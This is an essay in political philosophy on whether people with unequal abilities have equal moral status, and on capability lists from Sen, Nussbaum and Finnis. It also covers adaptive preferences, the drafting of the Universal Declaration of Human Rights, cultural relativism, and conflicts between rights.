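Kittay's arguments and Sesha's ability to enjoy music and to suffer both give good reasons to protect people like Sesha. But neither fully explains why her claims should be exactly as strong as everyone else's. Someone who is sure that her claims are equally strong has to look for a basis other than ability, or accept equality without a complete explanation.

### The case for unequal status

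Some philosophers think these attempts fail simply because people are not moral equals. In *Why We (Almost Certainly) Are Not Moral Equals* (2017), Stan Husi argues that it would be almost a miracle if people differed in so many ways and still had exactly the same status. People vary in intelligence, sympathy, self-control and decency, and a closer look can reveal differences in whatever property a philosopher chooses. Equality is only one of countless possible results, so those who believe in it should bear the burden of proof.

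Uwe Steinhoff makes a different argument against equality in a 2014 essay. If a murderer attacks an innocent woman, she may use force to defend herself but he may not use force to stop her, so their rights are unequal at that moment. Nor do we owe everyone equal concern, since parents may care more about their own children. Steinhoff thinks we can explain why slavery and murder are wrong by saying that people have rights against them, and that adding a claim about equal status contributes nothing to the explanation.

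Arneson's distinction between earned and unearned worth answers part of this. A murderer can lose rights through what he does even if he started with the same rights as his victim. Parents may favour their own children, and an egalitarian can say that all parents have the same permission. But Steinhoff's last point is harder to answer. If each of two people has a right not to be enslaved, that right protects them both whether or not anyone compares them.

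The comparison matters when rights or interests conflict. Suppose status is proportional to some ability, and a rescuer can save either five people who each score 60 or six people who each score 50. Both groups total 300, so she would have no reason to save the larger one. If the five each scored 61, she would have to let the six die. Most people find this appalling, and Husi can't make it less so by pointing out that egalitarians have failed to refute it.

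Husi could reply that status need not rise in proportion to ability. The 2025 paper on thresholds describes a view on which status rises quickly at first and then levels off. If people who score 60 had a status of 0.98 and those who score 50 had 0.97, saving six of the second group would be worth 5.82 and saving five of the first only 4.90. The difference in status would be so small that it would hardly ever affect a decision. This seems to me the sceptic's best position, because it gives up exact equality, which nobody has explained, but keeps most of what people want from it. But the sceptic must explain why status levels off, which is not much easier than explaining why it stops rising at a threshold.

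The history of unequal status also gives people good reason to be careful. In 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people might have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could live a higher life. Husi and Steinhoff do not defend anything like this. But Rashdall was wrong about the facts as well as about status, and many people who rank others are likely to make similar mistakes in their own favour. Arneson considers defending equality on these practical grounds alone, as a rule for people who cannot reliably measure each other's abilities, but he doubts that this captures what most people believe. We think the law should fully protect a woman with advanced dementia, even though nobody doubts that her abilities are reduced.

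### Why should rights require sameness?

After the Second World War, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked scientists to explain what was known about race. UNESCO's *The Race Concept* (1952) contains the two statements they wrote. A group of mostly sociologists drafted the first, published in July 1950. Physical anthropologists and geneticists criticised it for treating it as proven that races do not differ mentally. They objected most often to a passage that based universal brotherhood on an inborn drive to cooperate. UNESCO then invited twelve specialists from those two fields to write the second in June 1951.

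The 1951 group was more cautious about the science. They wrote that some inborn mental capacities might be more common in one population than in another, though nobody had proved it, and that differences within a population were at least as large. But they kept the main ethical claim of the 1950 statement, that equality "as an ethical principle in no way depends" on people being equal in endowment. They applied it more narrowly, to equality of opportunity and equality before the law.

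Both groups therefore avoided making anyone's rights depend on the results of intelligence research. They had good reason to, since a generation later Davis (1976), in *Evolution, Human Diversity, and Society*, still had to explain that a group's average does not determine the abilities of any one member. He concluded that we should judge people as individuals. That advice protects an able person from prejudice about her group but does nothing for a person whose own abilities are low, whereas the UNESCO principle protects both.

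The scientists did not say what equality does depend on. The 1950 group came closest when it wrote that all normal human beings can learn to share a common life, understand reciprocity and respect obligations. The 1951 group dropped that sentence from its conclusions. The capacity it described resembles Rawls's range property, and the word "normal" leaves out the same people that Rawls's property does.

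Hull, who denied that all humans share an essence, asked in 1986 why people would have to be essentially the same to have rights. He was uneasy about basing anything as important as human rights on biological similarities that evolution could change. His question suggests that it is better to ask what each right requires than to look for one property behind every right. A right not to be tortured requires only that a person can suffer, so a baby and a judge both have it. A right to choose one's own religion requires some understanding of religion. People who meet the condition for a right can all have it, even if they differ in other ways.

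The problem of degrees can still arise for each right. Someone who feels pain more intensely might seem to have a stronger right not to be tortured. But this inequality would have nothing to do with intelligence, and it would rarely matter, since torture is a terrible wrong to anyone who can suffer at all. Treating rights separately means giving up the idea that a single fact makes people equal in every respect, but it strongly protects nearly everyone, and on a firmer basis than Rawls's threshold does.

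### What unequal ability can justify

Equal moral status is compatible with hiring the better pilot. Williams argued that the reason for giving someone a good should fit that good. Illness is a reason to give someone medical care and skill is a reason to let someone operate, so a surgeon's skill does not entitle her to be treated first when she is ill.

Carter's critics complained that opacity respect would forbid ordinary judgements of people's abilities. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replies that individuals should not assess one another's basic abilities as agents, while the state must also refrain from assessing certain less basic ones. On this view, an orchestra can test how well a violinist plays, but it should not treat her as a lesser person if she plays badly.

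Whether ability also justifies higher pay is a separate question. In *Language Development, Human Intelligence, and Social Organization*, Chomsky (1978) replies to a magazine writer who thought that unequal intelligence posed a dilemma for egalitarians. He argues that the traits that lead to wealth depend on how a society works. In some societies, a willingness to cheat or kill brings success, and nobody thinks that people with this trait therefore deserve more. He is right that a natural advantage does not by itself justify a reward. Higher pay may still be useful if it persuades people to train for difficult jobs, and those who benefit from their work then have a reason to accept the higher pay.

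Ability can increase what others may demand of a person. A strong swimmer may have a duty to go in after a drowning child when a weak swimmer should only call for help. A trained doctor has duties at a road accident that other passers-by lack. Someone who could not understand what he was doing deserves less blame for it, and sometimes none. In these cases, greater ability adds to a person's duties but doesn't make their interests count for more.

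Low ability can also be a reason for extra help. Disabled people may benefit less from the same amount of money, because they spend some of it overcoming obstacles that other people don't face. But if they are worse off, each benefit to them counts for more under the Priority View. Suppose a grant would raise Maya's well-being by three units or Peter's by five, and Maya is much worse off. If a unit for Maya counts twice as much as a unit for Peter, her benefit counts as six against his five, so she should get the grant. If it counts only one and a half times as much, her benefit counts as 4.5 and Peter should get it. Both calculations assume that Maya and Peter have the same moral status.

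## Can one list of goods or rights serve people with different abilities and aims?

People with equal moral status may still need very different things. A government that owes something to all its citizens has to decide what to make equal, such as money, happiness, rights or opportunities. In *Equality of What?*, a 1979 Tanner Lecture on Human Values, Sen argued that the usual answers overlook how much people differ.

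### The same income, different lives

Suppose Amina and Beth live in the same town and each have £1,200 a year to spend on transport. Beth takes the bus at £2 a trip, so she can make 600 trips. Amina uses a wheelchair and can't board the buses, so she takes taxis at £12 a trip and can make only 100. Sen would say they convert the same goods into different capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something.

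Rawls judged how well off people are by their share of "primary goods", such as income, liberties and opportunities, which he thought every rational person wants. By that measure Amina is no worse off than Beth. A utilitarian might even move money from Amina to Beth, because £12 buys one trip for Amina and six for Beth. Someone who wants everyone to be equally happy would help Amina only if she was unhappy. Sen imagines a disabled man who is cheerful by temperament, or who accepts his disability as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. Because he is content, he would have no claim to help on this view, even though he still couldn't get across town.

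Rawls argued for initially leaving such people out, on the grounds that hard cases distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases exist and that milder differences are everywhere. People's needs vary with their health, climate, work and even body size.

Amina would need £7,200 a year to make as many trips as Beth, £6,000 more than she has. If 50 people in the town use wheelchairs, giving each of them £6,000 would cost £300,000 a year. Buses with ramps might cost less, and Amina could then travel for £2 like everyone else, so her capability depends on the town as well as on her body.

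Sen admitted that capabilities are hard to add up. If Amina travels less than Beth but is healthier, someone has to decide how much each matters, and he thought the weights would depend on the culture. He also pointed out that women tend to live longer than men given the same medical care. Nobody thinks hospitals should treat women worse to make life expectancy equal, so people must have claims to fair treatment as well as to capabilities.

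### Ten capabilities and seven goods

Sen never drew up an official list of the capabilities that matter. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he asks whether explaining human rights in terms of capabilities requires a full list, and he resists a fixed one because he wants people to decide what belongs on it through public discussion. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) answers that a theory of justice has to say which opportunities matter, since some are trivial and others, such as the opportunity to humiliate people, are bad. She lists ten capabilities that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires.

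The legal philosopher John Finnis proposed a list of seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). The table roughly matches them with Nussbaum's capabilities.

| Nussbaum's capability | What it includes | Nearest of Finnis's goods |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Life |
| Bodily health | Health, food and shelter | Life |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from violence, choice in sex and reproduction | No close match |
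| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, art, free expression and worship | Knowledge; aesthetic experience |
| Emotions | Loving, grieving and feeling justified anger | Friendship, in part |
| Practical reason | Forming an idea of a good life and planning for it | Practical reasonableness; religion, in part |
| Affiliation | Living with others, and being treated as an equal | Friendship |
| Other species | Living in relation to animals and nature | No close match |
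| Play | Laughter and recreation | Play |
| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, owning property, seeking work on equal terms | No close match |

Nussbaum thinks justice requires every citizen to reach an ample threshold in all ten capabilities on her list. Plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another, so a well-fed man whose government bans his religion still has a complaint. She thinks voting rights and religious freedom must be equal for everyone, but for housing it may be enough that everyone has a decent home.

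A person needs both personal abilities and suitable conditions to have one of these capabilities. A woman who argues well but lives under a government that jails its critics doesn't have the capability for political speech. Neither does a woman who lives in a free country but whose schooling never taught her to follow a political argument.

Two features of the list leave room for people with different aims. Each item is abstract, so countries can put it into practice differently. For example, Nussbaum thinks limits on speech that suit Germany might be too strict for the United States. The items are also opportunities, which people may decline to use. Sen gives the example of a fasting man, who goes as hungry as a starving man but could choose to eat.

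Finnis also allows for different aims, since he considers his seven goods equally fundamental and impossible to measure on a common scale. A scholar may devote her life to knowledge and hardly ever play, but she would be wrong to think play worthless. Finnis holds that the goods are self-evident, and that someone who denies that knowledge is worth having contradicts himself, since he presumably thinks his denial worth knowing. This argument works only against someone who denies that any knowledge is worth having. A person could consistently value a few useful truths and no other knowledge.

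The political economist Ian Gough reports that he and Len Doyal wrote a theory of human needs with remarkable similarities to Nussbaum's list before they had read her work. This is some evidence that careful people arrive at similar lists. But all three were academics in Britain or the United States, so the two lists aren't fully independent.

Similar lists also don't guarantee similar conclusions. Finnis thinks people must never choose directly against a basic good, and he uses this rule to condemn contraception and gay sex. Nussbaum's list rules out discrimination based on sexual orientation. In 1993 the two gave evidence on opposite sides of a lawsuit over an amendment to Colorado's constitution that barred laws protecting gay people from discrimination.

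### People who cannot reach the threshold

Nussbaum sets the same ten goals for people with cognitive disabilities as for everyone else, and thinks those who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. She rejects lower goals partly for practical reasons. Many children with Down syndrome can learn to read if someone teaches them, but schools long turned them away, and a lower goal would have seemed realistic while keeping them illiterate.

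That reason is weaker for a woman whose disability is so severe that she will never form a political opinion. Nussbaum would let a guardian vote for her. This would protect her interests and might make politicians pay more attention to people like her, but it would not give her the capability to take part in politics, because the guardian would choose how to vote.

In 2014 the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told governments to replace guardians, who decide for disabled people, with helpers who support them in deciding for themselves. This suits someone who can express a preference, even if only by pointing to a picture. If someone can't communicate any preference, the helper has to guess, and so differs little from a guardian.

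Some items on the list, such as health, affection, play, and freedom from violence, suit people with severe disabilities very well because a person needs little reasoning to benefit from them. The list suits these people least well on politics and practical reason, and Nussbaum says practical reason organises all the other capabilities. She excludes only people without any active striving, such as those in a permanent vegetative state, and she requires a person to have human parents. These conditions raise the question of what makes people equal in moral status.

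A threshold also gives little help in choosing between people who are below it. Suppose officials score people's ability to get about from 0 to 100, set the threshold at 50, and have the budget for 20 points of improvement. They could raise ten people from 48 to 50, or one severely disabled person from 10 to 30. They would choose the ten if they wanted to get as many people as possible to the threshold, but might choose the one if they gave priority to the worst off. Nussbaum says governments should move people closer to the threshold even when they can't yet get them over it, so she wouldn't only count how many people reach it. But she gives no rule for weighing the one person against the ten.

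### People who reject an item

People who think that one of these capabilities isn't worth having may still accept that others should have it. Many Amish Christians in the United States, for example, believe it is wrong to take part in politics. Nussbaum argues that they can still support everyone's right to vote, since nobody makes them use it. A woman who believes in the seclusion of women could likewise accept that others should be free to work outside the home.

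This works for people who reject an activity only for themselves. A father who thinks no girl should go to secondary school rejects the opportunity itself, and the list doesn't accommodate him. Nussbaum would say it shouldn't, because the list protects individuals, including his daughter, and not families.

Children are a harder case because they can't yet decide which opportunities to decline. Nussbaum accepts compulsory education as preparation for adult choice. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents argued that more schooling would draw the children away from their religion. If so, either decision would limit the children's later choices, since it would be hard to become a doctor after leaving school early, and staying might make it hard to remain Amish.

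New opportunities also affect people who don't use them. Once daughters can refuse an arranged marriage, a daughter who accepts one is choosing it, and her parents have less authority over her. A community that values unquestioned obedience can't preserve it just because its daughters never refuse. The list therefore affects some ways of life more than others, though a society that denied daughters the option to refuse would affect them much more.

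Some capabilities aren't really optional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that Bernard Williams asked what capability people gain when life expectancy rises, since they don't choose how long to live except by choosing when to die. Nussbaum herself denies that governments should offer respect as an option. She imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, which they can pay back for respectful treatment or keep and be humiliated. She thinks nobody should have to make that choice, which means governments must provide at least one item on the list whether or not people want it.

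### Wants that shrink to fit

People may also reject an item because they have never had a chance of getting it. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit poor options. Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Asked about their health, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The widows were very unlikely to have been that much healthier. They may have expected less of their health, though some may have thought it improper to complain to an interviewer.

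In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes a group of Indian women who had taken part in a government programme to make them more aware of their situation. When someone asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum rejects theories that base justice on existing preferences, because habit, fear and low expectations can distort even what people want for their own lives. Nussbaum (2014) adds that giving people real opportunities can prevent distorted preferences from forming and encourage people to hope for more.

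But not every preference that adapts to circumstances is suspect. Children stop wanting to fly like birds when they realize they can't, and nobody thinks they should start wanting it again. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never clearly defines "adaptive preference". If it means a preference for something that conflicts with the list, then dismissing people's objections to the list as adaptive would be circular.

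The philosopher Serene Khader has suggested a better test. She asks whether a person formed the preference under bad conditions, whether it harms their basic well-being, and whether they would probably change it under better conditions. A woman who eats last so that her husband can work may understand her own needs. She may be choosing the best of her bad options, and would stop eating last if she had her own income.

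Even this test needs care, because a programme that changes people's wishes may have taught them to want what its organisers want, just as schoolbooks changed Chinese students' political attitudes. The most convincing evidence would come from people who have lived with and without an opportunity and are free to go back. Such evidence would also help us interpret what contented disabled people say about their lives. A deaf woman who says she would not want to hear may have adapted to a loss, or she may know something about being deaf that hearing people don't. In either case, her contentment is not a reason to refuse her an interpreter.

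### Who decides what goes on the list?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum justifies her list partly by appealing to intuitions about dignity and partly by asking what people with informed desires would support. Alison Jaggar argues in *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006) that both methods let people who already accept the list decide whose intuitions are sound and whose desires are informed. Western academics could then discount a poor woman in India who disagreed with them, and neither method would prompt them to reconsider. Jaggar calls this illiberal and neo-colonial.

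Nussbaum defends her list as a proposal that anyone may challenge and that she has revised. She wants to persuade countries to adopt it and would allow force only against the gravest crimes. Each country's own courts and legislature would interpret the items. She also thinks the quality of an argument matters more than how many people support it. For centuries hardly anyone recognised that a wife had a right to refuse sex with her husband, and giving every existing opinion equal weight would have kept that right off the list.

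Her last point is a good reply to anyone who would settle the list by a vote, but Jaggar doesn't need to propose one. She does not reject the capabilities themselves, and she can ask for a procedure that gives those who disagree a serious hearing before someone decides that their desires are uninformed. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* tries to supply such a procedure with discourse ethics, which justifies rules by what people could agree to in free and equal discussion.

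Free and equal discussion requires several items on the list, including education, free speech and safety from violence. A girl whose father beats her for disagreeing with him can't take part as an equal. This is a reason to include those items whatever the discussion concludes. It is a much weaker reason to include play or relations with other species, and people who can't take part in any discussion would again depend on others to speak for them. Kao reaches a similarly mixed verdict in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, where she considers Nussbaum's feminism workable despite problems with its justification.

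### Agreeing about rights but not reasons

People might accept a list more easily if they didn't have to agree on why it is right. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO studied the philosophical basis of such rights. According to a United Nations document, UNESCO sent a questionnaire to about 150 philosophers around the world. Respondents disagreed widely about the basis of these rights. Gandhi, for example, wrote that rights come from doing one's duty.

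In his introduction to a collection of the replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain describes a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought his own Christian reasons were the true ones, but he also thought people could agree on what to do without sharing them.

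This story does not explain how the Declaration came about, though many people have since treated it as if it did. *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* concludes that UNESCO's attempt to shape the Declaration failed and that later writers misread it. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes Maritain's part in the drafting as marginal. Most of the published replies also came from Europe and North America, so the inquiry was a poor test of worldwide agreement. *The Myth of Universality* (2018) re-examines the inquiry for this reason.

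The vote on the Declaration in December 1948 is better evidence. Forty-eight countries voted for it, none voted against and eight abstained. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because the text included a right to change one's religion, while Pakistan's foreign minister defended that right from the Koran. So people reasoning from the same scripture disagreed about a right that people with entirely different beliefs accepted. But most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote, and the delegates spoke for governments, not for everyone they governed.

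According to The UNESCO Courier, the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir wrote in his reply to UNESCO that the days of closed civilisations with different conceptions of human rights were "gone for good". This was too optimistic, judging by how far countries' average views on homosexuality and obedience have since moved apart.

### The anthropologists change their minds

American anthropologists made the best-known early objection to the Declaration. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Human rights* recounts that in 1947 Melville Herskovits asked how it could apply to all human beings and not just state the values of Western Europe and America. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that he wrote for himself, though many later took his text for the association's position. He thought talk of universal rights would carry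 Western ideas of the individual and private property into other societies and serve imperial aims.

Pomona College's *Anthropologists and moral relativism* finds three arguments in his text. The first is that individuals need their own culture to be free, so others should leave it alone. The second is that Europeans had done so much harm that people needed every possible defence against them. The third is that each culture has its own moral standards and should define its members' rights. Only the third argument opposes universal values altogether, and the first depends on one, since it assumes that everyone's freedom matters.

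Herskovits also had to explain what was wrong with governments that conquer weaker peoples. He hoped that their citizens' underlying cultural values might restrain these governments, but that would not work if those values favoured conquest. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) uses this passage to show how hard it is to believe in human rights while refusing to judge other societies.

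The American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) takes a very different position. It starts from the Universal Declaration and adds rights for groups and a right to a clean environment. It also includes a right for people to realise their capacity for culture, as long as they don't reduce the same capacity in others. That condition matters most, because it lets outsiders object when a culture silences some of its own members.

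By 1999 many anthropologists had worked with indigenous peoples who used human rights to protect themselves. These were the people Herskovits had wanted to protect, so their use of rights is evidence against his prediction that rights would mainly serve empires. It is weaker evidence that they accepted every right on the list. The 2020 statement adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of rights on another. If a government interprets equal rights for women as compatible with forbidding them to travel alone, it is hard to see how the association could object without preferring its own interpretation.

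### Overlapping consensus and thin morality

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls tried to show how people who disagree about religion and philosophy could share principles of justice. He called this agreement an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support freedom of religion because faith must be free to be genuine, and an atheist might support it because people are entitled to run their own lives. Each has a moral reason to support it, so neither would give it up if they became more powerful. Rawls contrasted this with a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, where each side might have suppressed the other if it had been strong enough.

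Nussbaum hopes for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus on her ten capabilities. But Rawls included only reasonable doctrines, whose followers accept that others will disagree and are willing to live with them on fair terms. This excludes people who want the state to enforce their religion. Excluding them is a defensible way to decide how to live together, but a consensus that leaves out some of those who disagree most doesn't show that everyone agrees. Rawls later proposed a much shorter list of rights for judging foreign governments. It included subsistence, security, freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience, but no equal right to vote.

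Michael Walzer, in *Thick and Thin* (1994), begins with marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, though he knew little about their society. They wanted the government to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. Walzer calls what he shared with them thin morality. If they had gone on to discuss how to pay for health care, they would have drawn on their own history and traditions, which make up a thick morality. He thinks people begin with thick moralities and notice the overlap when something terrible happens, such as murder, torture or tyranny, rather than beginning with a thin morality and building on it.

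Like Wong's relativism, Walzer's view fits the evidence that people agree more about kinds of wrong than about priorities. It also explains how people can recognise an injustice abroad without knowing what would be just there. But overlap among existing moralities shows only what people accept, so a thin morality based on it could not have given anyone grounds to condemn slavery while many societies approved of it.

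### When rights conflict

Countries can accept the same rights but disagree about which should give way when two of them conflict. Germany and the United States both accept freedom of speech and the equal dignity of citizens. Yet Germany punishes people who deny the Holocaust, while American courts upheld the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, a town where many survivors lived.

People's reasons for valuing a right help determine what it covers. Someone who values free speech because it helps people discover the truth may see little loss in banning a proven lie. Someone who values it because governments can't be trusted to decide what is true will object to the ban. They could both sign the same declaration without noticing the difference. The American philosopher McKeon, discussing UNESCO's inquiry in *The Philosophic Bases and Material Circumstances of the Rights of Man*, wrote that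 people can agree on what to do without agreeing on philosophy, but also that solving practical problems involves philosophical commitments.

Maritain thought that liberals, communists and people who shared his outlook might write identical lists of rights but apply them very differently, because they ranked the rights differently. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce was more pessimistic. He told UNESCO that any compromise declaration would be either empty or arbitrary.

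Croce went too far, because even a general list rules some things out. The Universal Declaration gives everyone equal access to public service in their country and entitles the family to protection by society. The district clerk who hires his cousin could appeal to the family provision, but protecting families in general doesn't require him to favour his own. The text therefore supports the stranger. The list doesn't settle the matter, but a society that would hire the cousin has to change its practice or argue that the equal-access provision doesn't cover casual labour.

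According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcus Düwell doubts that Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities gives much guidance on contested questions, because she doesn't rank the capabilities. Nussbaum thinks that when two of them conflict, any choice may wrong someone, even if one choice is clearly better, and that people should then look for a way to end the conflict. For example, poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and Nussbaum reports that this almost eliminated illiteracy there.

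Kerala's solution worked because the conflict came from poverty, but more money and ingenuity would not settle whether Germany should allow Holocaust denial. When money is short, Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit recommend starting with whatever opens up other opportunities. For example, a loan allowed Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, to earn a living without going back to her violent husband. This is good advice about what to do first, but it can't settle how much one person's health is worth compared with another's education.

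Thin lists avoid many of these conflicts because they consist mostly of prohibitions. Even a very poor government can obey bans on torture, slavery and murder all at once. These bans protect people of every ability and guide action, though governments sometimes evade them by redefining words. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that nearly drowning prisoners during interrogation did not count as torture.

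But a list of prohibitions does little for Amina, because running buses she can't board doesn't violate a ban on torture or slavery. Unequal abilities make help more important, and help costs money that governments could spend on something else. Most of the world's governments have ratified the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires them to provide it. Under the convention, employers, schools and others must make reasonable changes for disabled people unless the burden would be disproportionate or undue. Governments could agree to that wording partly because it sets no figure for how much a change, such as a ramp, may cost.
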